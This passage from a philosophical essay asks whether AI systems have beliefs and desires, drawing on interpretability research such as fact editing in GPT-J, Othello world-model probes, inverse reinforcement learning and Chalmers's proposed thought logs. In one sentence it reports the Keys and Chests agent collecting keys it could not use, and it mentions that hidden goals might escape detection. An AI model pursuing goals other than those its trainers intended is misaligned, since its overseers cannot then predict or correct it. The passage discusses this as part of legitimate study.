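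*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses these arguments against David Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", which would translate a system's internal processes into a running record of its attitudes. It argues that if several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint equally well, there may be no unique record to recover, and the log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. It concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. The abstract doesn't give an example of an AI system with two equally good interpretations, but a 2025 mathematical paper does.

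### A medical AI with two possible models

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how well an observer can predict an AI system in a new situation after watching it in a familiar one. They assumed, in the observer's favour, that the system acts as if it had a model of causes and effects and picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assumed that its beliefs about what its actions do in the familiar situation are correct, and that the observer knows what it is trying to achieve.

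In their example, the system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, which is recorded as 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The system will now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
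|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 | Only 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Only 1 | Neither | Only 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Only 0 | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Only 1 | Only 0 |
| **Success of treatment 0** | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Success of treatment 1** | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two models agree about everything, so the system would behave the same way with either. With the drug, a system with model A should prescribe treatment 1 and a system with model B should prescribe treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree about the other 60% of patients, because nobody has seen what happens when their blood pressure changes.

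An observer can sometimes still rule out an action. Suppose they assume the worst about one action in all the unseen cases and the best about another. If the first still does better, the system will not choose the second. Here, treatment 1 works for at least 40% of patients on the drug (types 1 and 4). Treatment 0 works for at least 20% (type 4), and for 80% if it also works for the unseen 60%. Since 40% is less than 80%, the observer can't rule out treatment 0. They can't rule out treatment 1 either, because it might work for everyone.

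Now suppose that 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 had worked for people in that group who make up 70% of all patients, compared with 30% for treatment 0. The drug would change the blood pressure of only the other 10%, so treatment 0 could work for at most 40% of all patients with the drug. The observer would then know that the system will avoid treatment 0, without knowing which model it has. In simple cases like this, the observer can make such a prediction only if one treatment's lead among the patients already at the new blood pressure is larger than the share of patients whose blood pressure will change.

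Bellot and colleagues show that watching the system in several environments can narrow the range of possible models. But if the observer and the system know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any action.

They also considered what the system believes about the harm and unfairness of its decisions. They count a treatment as harmful if the patient would have done better on a default treatment. Without the drug, treatment 1 works for everyone whose blood pressure is 1, so it can harm only patients whose blood pressure is 0. In that group, each treatment works for a third of the patients, or 20% of all patients. If the system believes that the two treatments help different people in that group, as in the table, it thinks that giving everyone treatment 1 instead of treatment 0 harms 20% of all patients. It may instead believe that they help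 the same people, so that treatment 1 harms nobody. Its behaviour is consistent with both beliefs and with any in between.

The result for fairness is worse. Here, a decision counts as fair if the system believes the outcome would have been just as good had the patient belonged to a different group, such as another gender. An observer can never conclude from the system's behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are even close to fair.

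These limits assume that the observer knows the system's goal. If the system has learned its own idea of health, they get wider. An observer who knows the goal completely can conclude that the system considers treatment 1 at most 0.4 worse than treatment 0. If the system's idea of health is only guaranteed to agree with a good test result 90% of the time, the figure rises to 0.64. If there is no known connection between the system's idea of health and the test result, the figure is 1, the largest possible value, and the observer can learn nothing from behaviour about which treatment the system prefers.

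### Finding beliefs when the goal is known

An observer who can watch the system in many more situations can infer much more from its behaviour. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes the best decision after each of a large set of changes to its environment must have learned a model of what causes what there. The theorem covers almost all tasks in which the agent's decision affects how well it does but not the environment itself. If the agent makes small mistakes, an observer can still recover an approximate version of this model.

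Their proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's choice changes. In the medical example, we could give the blood pressure drug to a random fraction of patients, tell the system the fraction but not who received the drug, and slowly raise the fraction. Without the drug, treatment 1 leads by 0.2. Under model B, it trails by 0.4 once everyone takes the drug, so the system should switch to treatment 0 when a third of patients are taking it. Under model A, the system should never switch.

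Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the idea to agents that pursue goals over many steps. Their method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action shows which one it thinks is easier to achieve. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use a similar set of choices. To illustrate, suppose a sticky door opens on 73% of pushes and the agent will push it nine times. Given a choice between exactly six openings and exactly seven, a perfect agent aims for seven, because seven is more likely if the chance of opening is above 70%. Given a choice between exactly seven and exactly eight, it again aims for seven, because eight is more likely only if the chance is above 80%. An observer who sees both choices can infer that the chance is between 70% and 80%, and will estimate the midpoint, 75%.

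In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error in an estimated probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the greatest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If p is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 parts and 0.05 for goals with 201. The agent may still know little about very rare events. An agent that only ever pursues immediate results need not know any of these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues proved that no method could recover them from its choices.

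The theorem has a demanding condition, that the agent does reasonably well at every goal up to a certain length. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Lu and colleagues proved that an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit once goals can be long enough. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as what happens when it pushes a particular door. An agent can pass the test for one door and fail it for another, which is closer to how we usually talk about beliefs. To certify that an agent knows a transition, however, the researcher must already know the transition's true probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even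 under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the earlier theorem to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that the result also holds for less general agents.

These theorems are consistent with the limits that Bellot and colleagues found. Their observer had watched the system in one situation, whereas these methods need its choices across a great many changes or goals. The trade-off between belief and desire also remains, because the researcher gives the agent its goals and assumes that it pursues them. Richens and colleagues point out that we can work out any one of an agent's policy, goal and model of the world from the other two.

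They set out to recover how the environment really works, not what the agent believes about it. But they show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we assume that the agent acts almost as well as possible according to that model. An agent that wrongly believed the door opened on 40% of pushes would then reveal its mistake through its choices.

### Finding goals when the beliefs are known

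Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent finds rewarding from what it does. In one maze from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when doing so doesn't make its path to x longer. The researcher can tell which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then y must be rewarding too.

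With complete control over the environment, Amin and Singh can measure the value of every square. They first find the best and worst squares by offering the agent choices between pairs. They then let it either stay on some other square or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst. If the best square is worth 1 and the worst 0, and the agent turns down a 50% chance of the best but accepts a 75% chance, the square it was on is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further experiment halves the range, and one experiment can test all the squares at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares.

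No experiment can determine the units of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. The units are as arbitrary here as they were for the mouse and its cheese. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and acts as it does by chance.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. From a single maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes that the program chose for how much they would reveal, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also chooses environments one after another, for cases where the agent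 is a human expert whose time is expensive.

The method assumes that the agent wants the same things in every maze and always acts in the best way to get them, which requires it to know where the walls are. If the agent wrongly believed a wall blocked the way to x, it would go to y, and the researcher would conclude that it valued y more than it did.

### How much this matters for explanation

Indeterminacy usually makes an explanation less precise without defeating it. We can explain why an agent went to x without knowing the units of its rewards, so Davidson's comparison with temperature works well in that case. It works less well for models A and B, which predict different prescriptions, so at most one can be right. But not knowing which, if either, is right is the ordinary kind of ignorance Chomsky had in mind, and we could remove it by watching the system treat patients who take the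 drug.

We can also explain some of what the system does before finding out which model is correct. Under both models, it prescribes treatment 1 to patients without the drug because it wants them to recover and expects 60% of them to do so, compared with 40% on treatment 0. We can't yet explain its behaviour by saying it believes treatment 1 would work better if everyone's blood pressure were 1, because that is true only under model A. A thought log could likewise record the attitudes on which all the acceptable interpretations agree and give a range for the rest. The conference abstract says a unique record may not exist. This log would not be one, but people could still use it to predict and explain behaviour.

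The umbrella is a harder case, because the two interpretations have no relevant belief or desire in common. If both remain acceptable, "it took the umbrella because it believed it would rain" is unjustified, and making it vaguer will not help. We need charity to rule out the interpretation on which the agent believes the opposite of every forecast. Training gives some support for charity about an AI system's beliefs, since a system that earned its rewards by predicting the weather has probably learned something true about forecasts. Charity about goals is riskier. The agent in Keys and Chests earned its rewards by opening chests, yet it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

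If two interpretations fit all of an agent's possible behaviour and satisfy every constraint, an interpretationist may say there is nothing further to know. A representationalist can't accept this, because on that view the agent either has an inner state that represents rain or doesn't, and finding out requires looking inside the agent.

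## Whether a matching state must exist inside the machine

Many people who study neural networks share the representationalist's demand for an inner cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, as giving falsifiable explanations that describe causal mechanisms. An interpretationist asks only whether attributing a belief predicts what an agent does. A hypothetical machine that behaves just like a believer but has nothing inside that resembles a belief would pass the interpretationist's test and fail the representationalist's.

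### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers records those in which the second party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints a fourth, and so on.

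The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun beforehand. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. We would think the man a genius until we learned his method. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He did not require a machine to work as people do. In his view, Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent, as long as they weren't looking up their replies in a table.

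Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also raises a problem for belief. Suppose Aunt Bertha keeps her keys in a drawer. The machine says so when someone asks where they are, and when someone asks how to lock up, it tells them to look in the drawer first. We can predict both replies by supposing that the machine believes the keys are in the drawer. But the replies come from separate entries, so a programmer can change "drawer" to "jar" in one without changing the other. If Aunt Bertha came to think the keys were in the jar, both her answers would change. Attributing the belief to the machine therefore predicts its replies but fails the intervention test, because there is no single state to change.

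Fodor's conditions on belief (content, causal powers and largely true everyday generalizations) help identify what the table lacks. Each entry has causal powers, since it produces a reply, and anyone can read it as an English sentence. But it produces that reply only after one exact conversation. A belief about the keys should combine with a wish to lock up, or with a fear of burglars, and lead to a different action in each case.

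One reply is that nobody could build the table. Block estimated that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from about 10^15 meaningful ones, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an analysis of what "intelligent" means. That is a fair answer to an analysis, but it matters less if the question is what a real chatbot's conversation is evidence of. No real system can store a reply to every possible conversation, so one that replies sensibly in a great many new conversations must be doing more than looking up replies.

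Interpretationists can also accept Block's example and keep their view. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, thought that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to speaking a language would have as good a claim as a person to know what its words meant, however different its mechanism. Dennett, in *True Believers*, held that we don't have to find inner representations before we attribute beliefs. If the intentional stance works on some object, we then have a reason to look for inner states that we can treat as representations. On this view, we could attribute beliefs to a chatbot before looking for such states inside it, and the attribution could stand even if we found none.

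*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski 2024) gives more weight to what happens inside the machine. When a child passes a test of understanding, we can reasonably suppose that the child passed in the way an adult would, because we already know that children's brains resemble adults' brains. We know nothing similar about a language model, so we can infer less from the same result. The paper's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for seven times two, but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. An interpretationist could have discovered this without examining Hans's brain, by asking him questions when nobody he could see knew the answer. Block's table is a harder case for the interpretationist because no further question would expose it within the hour.

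### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Eliminativists expect that nothing inside people or machines will turn out to correspond to belief or desire. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that our everyday understanding of one another, which philosophers call folk psychology, is an empirical theory and so could turn out to be false. It has laws, such as that anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so. He compared these laws, which relate propositions, with the laws of physics, which relate numbers, such as the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m.

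Churchland thought folk psychology had a poor record. It sheds almost no light on mental illness, sleep, memory or how people catch a ball on the run. It has special trouble with learning, because infants and animals learn without language and have to acquire the ability to form and use beliefs. It has also made little progress. People no longer explain storms by the anger of the sea, but they still explain one another much as Sophocles did. Churchland also thought a good theory should fit with theories in related fields, and he doubted that neuroscience could absorb folk psychology.

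He admitted that these failures did not yet show that the theory was false. Many of them concern things that few people try to explain by beliefs and desires. "She went to the shop because she wanted milk" can be true even if wanting milk has nothing to do with sleep. Similarly, someone who explains a chatbot's reply by a belief isn't trying to explain how training set the chatbot's weights. A mechanical theory that predicted the same actions better would be a stronger challenge.

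Even a badly mistaken theory may be about real things. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that eliminativists often move from "folk psychology is seriously mistaken" to "there are no beliefs" without giving an explicit argument for the step. They add that people use "folk psychology" for several things, some of which make no claims and so can't be false. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. Chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. To show that beliefs do not exist, an eliminativist has to show that nothing in the correct theory of the mind is enough like them.

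### Sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made an argument of this kind using a neural network they had trained. They argued that if human memory works like their network, then there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does.

They began with an assumption they found in folk psychology, that each belief is a separate state with its own content and effects. They called this "propositional modularity". For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go to her office because of only one of those desires. She is in the same position as the delivery robot with two reasons to drive west.

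Their Network A had to sort sixteen sentences into true and false. The input for each sentence was sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it was supposed to have. The table shows three of these sentences and one they added later for a second network.

| Sentence | Animal | Has | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
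| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (added later) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

The network worked as follows:

1. Each of sixteen input units took the value of one digit.
2. Each of four hidden units multiplied the inputs by its own weights, added the results together with a fixed number called a bias, and turned the total into an activation. For "Dogs have fur", the four activations were 21, 75, 73 and 12.
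3. A single output unit combined the four activations in the same way. Ramsey and colleagues read a result near 1 as "true" and a result near 0 as "false".
4. During training, a learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones.

The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the sixteen, so it had done more than memorise a list.

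It is hard to find a belief that dogs have fur in this network. Eight inputs are on for "Dogs have fur", and six of them are also on for "Cats have fur". The other two are on for every sentence about dogs. All the sentences pass through the same four hidden units, so changing a weight to remove one fact will usually disturb others. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that we can't sensibly ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence helped to cause an output.

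They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they saw no systematic link between these differences and separate beliefs. They also argued that the many possible networks that store the fact that dogs have fur share no feature that a network theorist could use in a law. In folk psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur are all alike in a way that helps to predict what they will do.

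However, the codes suggest an exception. The ninth and tenth inputs are on for "Fish have eggs" and off for the other sixteen sentences. An experimenter could therefore alter the eight weights from those two inputs and change Network B's answer about fish eggs without changing any other answer it was trained to give. These weights aren't a belief that fish have eggs, because "Dogs have eggs" would use them too. But they show that a network can have more separable parts than it appears to, and that the way to find them is to change weights and see which answers change.

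### Replies to the network argument

Some critics proposed that a network's belief that dogs have fur is its pattern of hidden activations, 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably haven't thought about it today. But the network has the pattern only while processing the sentence, and it can have only one pattern at a time.

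Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions aren't separate enough to count as beliefs. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have used both, and Clouseau infers that he is lying. According to folk psychology, Clouseau may have inferred this from the fact about the hotel alone. In the network, the same weights underlie every disposition, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one disposition to contribute to the inference while another did not.

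Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might store facts separately in some code that nobody has noticed. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still erase that sentence and leave the rest. They accepted that finding such a code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

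Radu Bogdan argues in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that when we explain what people do, we treat them as solving problems and take no view on how their minds store information. Propositional modularity may mean only that some mechanism underlies our beliefs, in which case a network could be that mechanism. If it means that the mechanism has a separate part for each belief, then in his view it is not part of folk psychology. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* similarly compares beliefs to tables and chairs, which do not cease to exist because a scientific theory has no place for middle-sized objects.

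Bogdan is probably right that most people have no opinion about how the brain stores beliefs. But Alice's case shows that they assume more than he allows, because they distinguish between her wanting to send e-mail and her going to the office for that reason. We can't always tell which desire she acted on by asking what she would have done without one of them. As Ramsey and colleagues point out, if she had not wanted to see her assistant, she might still have gone to send e-mail. To say which desire she acted on that day, we seem to need a fact about what was happening inside her.

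### Editing a single fact

Researchers have since found something like the separable storage that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continues with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model stopped giving that answer. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought back "Paris". Apart from activations just before the output, which would be expected to matter, the most important were in a middle layer.

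Researchers can adjust that layer so that the model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Related answers change too, so the edited model will advise someone who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome. In Block's machine, a programmer would have to find and rewrite the entry about flights separately. The spread of the change in the model is some evidence that its different answers draw on the same stored information.

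The edit still falls short of changing a belief. Chalmers notes that when the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could recall either one from the other. The method is also sensitive to wording, and treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Researchers may have changed an association between words, which overlaps with the belief but is not the same thing.

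Ramsey and colleagues' question of whether a particular stored fact contributed to an answer makes sense, and an experimenter can investigate it by removing the fact or putting it back. Their objection to dispositions also loses some of its force. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would hold its standing beliefs and its activations would hold its current judgements. If an edit to the weights changes a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower but leaves its other answers alone, then that disposition is separable in the way Ramsey and colleagues required. How cleanly dispositions can be separated will vary between facts and between networks, so no general argument about networks can settle the matter.

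### What is left for a belief to cause

Even if researchers find a separable state that carries the right content, a further objection is that the network's arithmetic already accounts for everything the network does. The inputs and weights fix the activations, and the activations fix the probability of each output, so a belief seems to play no additional part in causing the output. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this objection, known as the exclusion problem, about people. If brain activity is enough to cause an action, then a belief that is something more than that activity is not needed to cause it.

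If a belief were identical to the numbers inside a network, two networks with different numbers could not share a belief, and a network could not keep the same belief after even a small change in its weights.

A made-up agent shows how two other answers work. It has two activations, and it goes left if their sum is positive and right otherwise. Seeing a key on the left makes the sum positive, and seeing one on the right makes it negative, so we might take a positive sum to be the belief that the key is on the left. In one case, the activations are 3 and 1, so the agent goes left.

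| What we change | Activations | Sum | Supposed belief | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 and 1 | 4 | Key on the left | Left |
| The numbers but not the belief | 1 and 3 | 4 | Key on the left | Left |
| The numbers but not the belief | 5 and −2 | 3 | Key on the left | Left |
| The belief | −3 and 1 | −2 | Key on the right | Right |

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered that a property can explain an effect without producing it. They called this "program explanation". In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but if it had missed, another would have broken it, because the temperature of the water ensured that some molecule would. In the same way, the agent's belief ensures that it will go left, whether the activations are 3 and 1 or 5 and −2. Someone who knows only that they were 3 and 1 doesn't know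 this. But in Jackson and Pettit's account the activations still cause the agent to go left, and Fodor wanted the belief itself to have causal powers.

On James Woodward's interventionist account, one thing causes another, roughly, if we could change the second by intervening on the first. Changing the agent's belief changes which way it goes, so the belief is a cause. The activations are causes too, but that doesn't make the belief any less of one. The belief better explains why the agent went left instead of right, because the activation values, 3 and 1, include detail that made no difference. The agent would have gone the same way if the two numbers had been swapped.

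Michael Baumgartner objected that an intervention is supposed to change one cause while holding the others fixed, and nobody can change the sum while holding both activations fixed. Woodward replied that the rule does not apply to things that can't vary independently. His reply seems right, since we say that heating the water cracked the flask, although nobody could heat the water without changing the motion of its molecules.

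Neither answer shows that the agent has beliefs. On Woodward's account, any quantity we can calculate from a network's activations counts as a cause if it affects the network's output. The sum looks like a belief about the key only because it also depends on where the agent saw the key. So we need separate evidence for what a state is about and for whether it is a belief, a desire or something else.

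### A log of a machine's attitudes

Chalmers proposes to gather such evidence systematically, in a project he calls "propositional interpretability", which means explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. He thinks researchers need to know which proposition a system represents, not just which concepts are active in it. The concepts of killing and of humans might both be active whether the system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. A system that represents that banks often refuse loans to some group may believe this or may have it as a goal.

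His long-term aim is to produce a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. His sample log for a game of chess records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A more ambitious log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. The delivery robot kept such a record because its programmer had labelled the entries, but to produce a thought log for a network that nobody had labelled, researchers would have to recover the labels from the network itself.

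To decide whether a machine has a matching state, we need a theory of what gives an inner state its content. Chalmers draws two principles from philosophers' many theories. According to the information principle, a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the right conditions, such as those in which the system learned. According to the use principle, it represents cats if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at cats. Researchers can look for the correlation with a probe and test the use with an intervention. Chalmers expects that a good theory will need both principles, because correlation works badly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

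No log could list all of a system's beliefs, since a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers would restrict the log to attitudes that are active or important. The more serious difficulty is that most current methods test only for propositions that researchers choose in advance. They would miss a goal that nobody had thought of, which may be the most important kind of goal for safety. The editing experiments also provide little evidence about attitudes other than belief.

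### Whether behaviour has to come first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that methods of this kind can tell one attitude from another. Their main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A builder pricing a job may think that the timber will probably come on time but accept that it will arrive late, because wrongly counting on prompt delivery would be ruinous.

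Inside a network, belief and acceptance could look much the same. Each would affect the output, occur across many subjects and fit reasonably well with other states of its kind. A probe that separates sentences labelled "true" from sentences labelled "false" might therefore be detecting either one. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell them apart by varying the circumstances. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance should change with what is at stake.

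The behavioural test is hard to apply because the same change in behaviour can have more than one explanation. Suppose a travel agent program booking a shopping trip plans on the 9.40 train being punctual, but books an earlier one when we add that the passenger will miss an operation if they are late. It may have stopped accepting that the 9.40 would be punctual. Or it may have been 90% confident all along, and a 10% risk that was fine for a shopping trip is too high for an operation. This is the trade-off between belief and desire again, and we would need further cases to separate the two explanations.

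Friedman and Duede's broader criticism is that we can't tell what an inner state does without knowing what the whole system does in its normal surroundings. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark with a weak electric field, and researchers used to study them by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, researchers learned that broad signals like these mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

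Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models by observing their behaviour while varying their training, instructions, tools and earlier conversation. In a study they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them make choices, such as which kind of utensils to use. After the models had debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. The result is therefore useful for predicting what models will do, but it doesn't show whether a belief explains the shift.

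They still want researchers to look inside the machine. Their argument supports combining behavioural and internal evidence, for example by raising the stakes and checking whether the state a probe picked out also changes. Behavioural evidence has limits too, as the example of the medical AI with two possible models showed.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give inner evidence a much smaller role. They hold that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense, and that philosophers should not start from the low-level details of how these systems compute. Friedman and Duede read them as arguing that findings about a network's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Someone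 who only recorded neurons firing would never find the module, but nobody could explain how the brain worked without referring to it.

The example is less persuasive for a computer. A language model's output depends on its program, its weights, its input and some random choices, so whatever constrains the output must be among these, even if a probe would miss it. Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they deny that inner evidence is sufficient, since a state with the right content might be an acceptance, or might have no effect on behaviour. Inner evidence may not be necessary either, because we attribute beliefs to other people every day without looking inside their heads. But it can still count against an attribution. If engineers opened a chatbot and found Block's table, most of us would stop explaining its replies by its beliefs, even if those explanations had predicted the replies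 well.

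## What beliefs explain in language models

Suppose engineers open a chatbot and find no table of replies, only weights and activations. They still need a way to tell whether any of these amount to a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions that an inner state should meet:

- Accuracy: when researchers decode the state, the results are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
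- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to sentences built with "not", "and" and "or".
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

All four come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because the usual way of measuring a person's beliefs doesn't work on a language model. We can find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by having them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it.

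Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is a version of the charity that Davidson and Lewis asked of an interpreter. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be fairer to a model trained on misleading text, but decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. Their uniformity requirement helps researchers, but an interpretationist has no reason to impose it. A model that represented truth differently in every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read its beliefs about a new subject without first learning how it represented truth there.

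The use condition is close to the intervention test. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

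### A board game without a board

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. They reply that critics who make this argument confuse what training rewards with how the network achieves it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and people came to track the truth in the process. An experiment with the board game Othello had already given a small but clear example of how a network might come to do the same.

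In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as E3 or D6. The model was trained only to predict the next move, and was given neither the board nor the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

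They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when they applied it to an untrained network.

This result didn't show that the network used a board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board from them. The poor result on the untrained network makes this less likely, since that network receives the moves too. But even if the trained network did compute the board, it might not have used the board to predict moves.

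Li and colleagues therefore changed the board inside the network. They paused its calculation partway through, adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, and then let the calculation continue. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they could compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's training included no game that led to such a board, so it could hardly have learned its predictions for these boards one by one.

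The intervention therefore supports a stronger claim than the probe does. If we say the network predicted D3 because it took the disc on E6 to be black, we also make a claim about what it would have predicted if it had taken the disc to be white, and researchers can check that claim. The explanation doesn't need to include a desire to win, since the network learned from random games and only had to predict legal moves.

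In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The first researchers' linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, were only about 75% accurate at telling black, white and empty squares apart. With the new categories, linear probes reached 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. So a failed probe may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong concept.

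They also found a limit to the explanation. From about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right in a layer before the one where it got the whole board right. It may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Altering its representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so that representation was still one of their causes.

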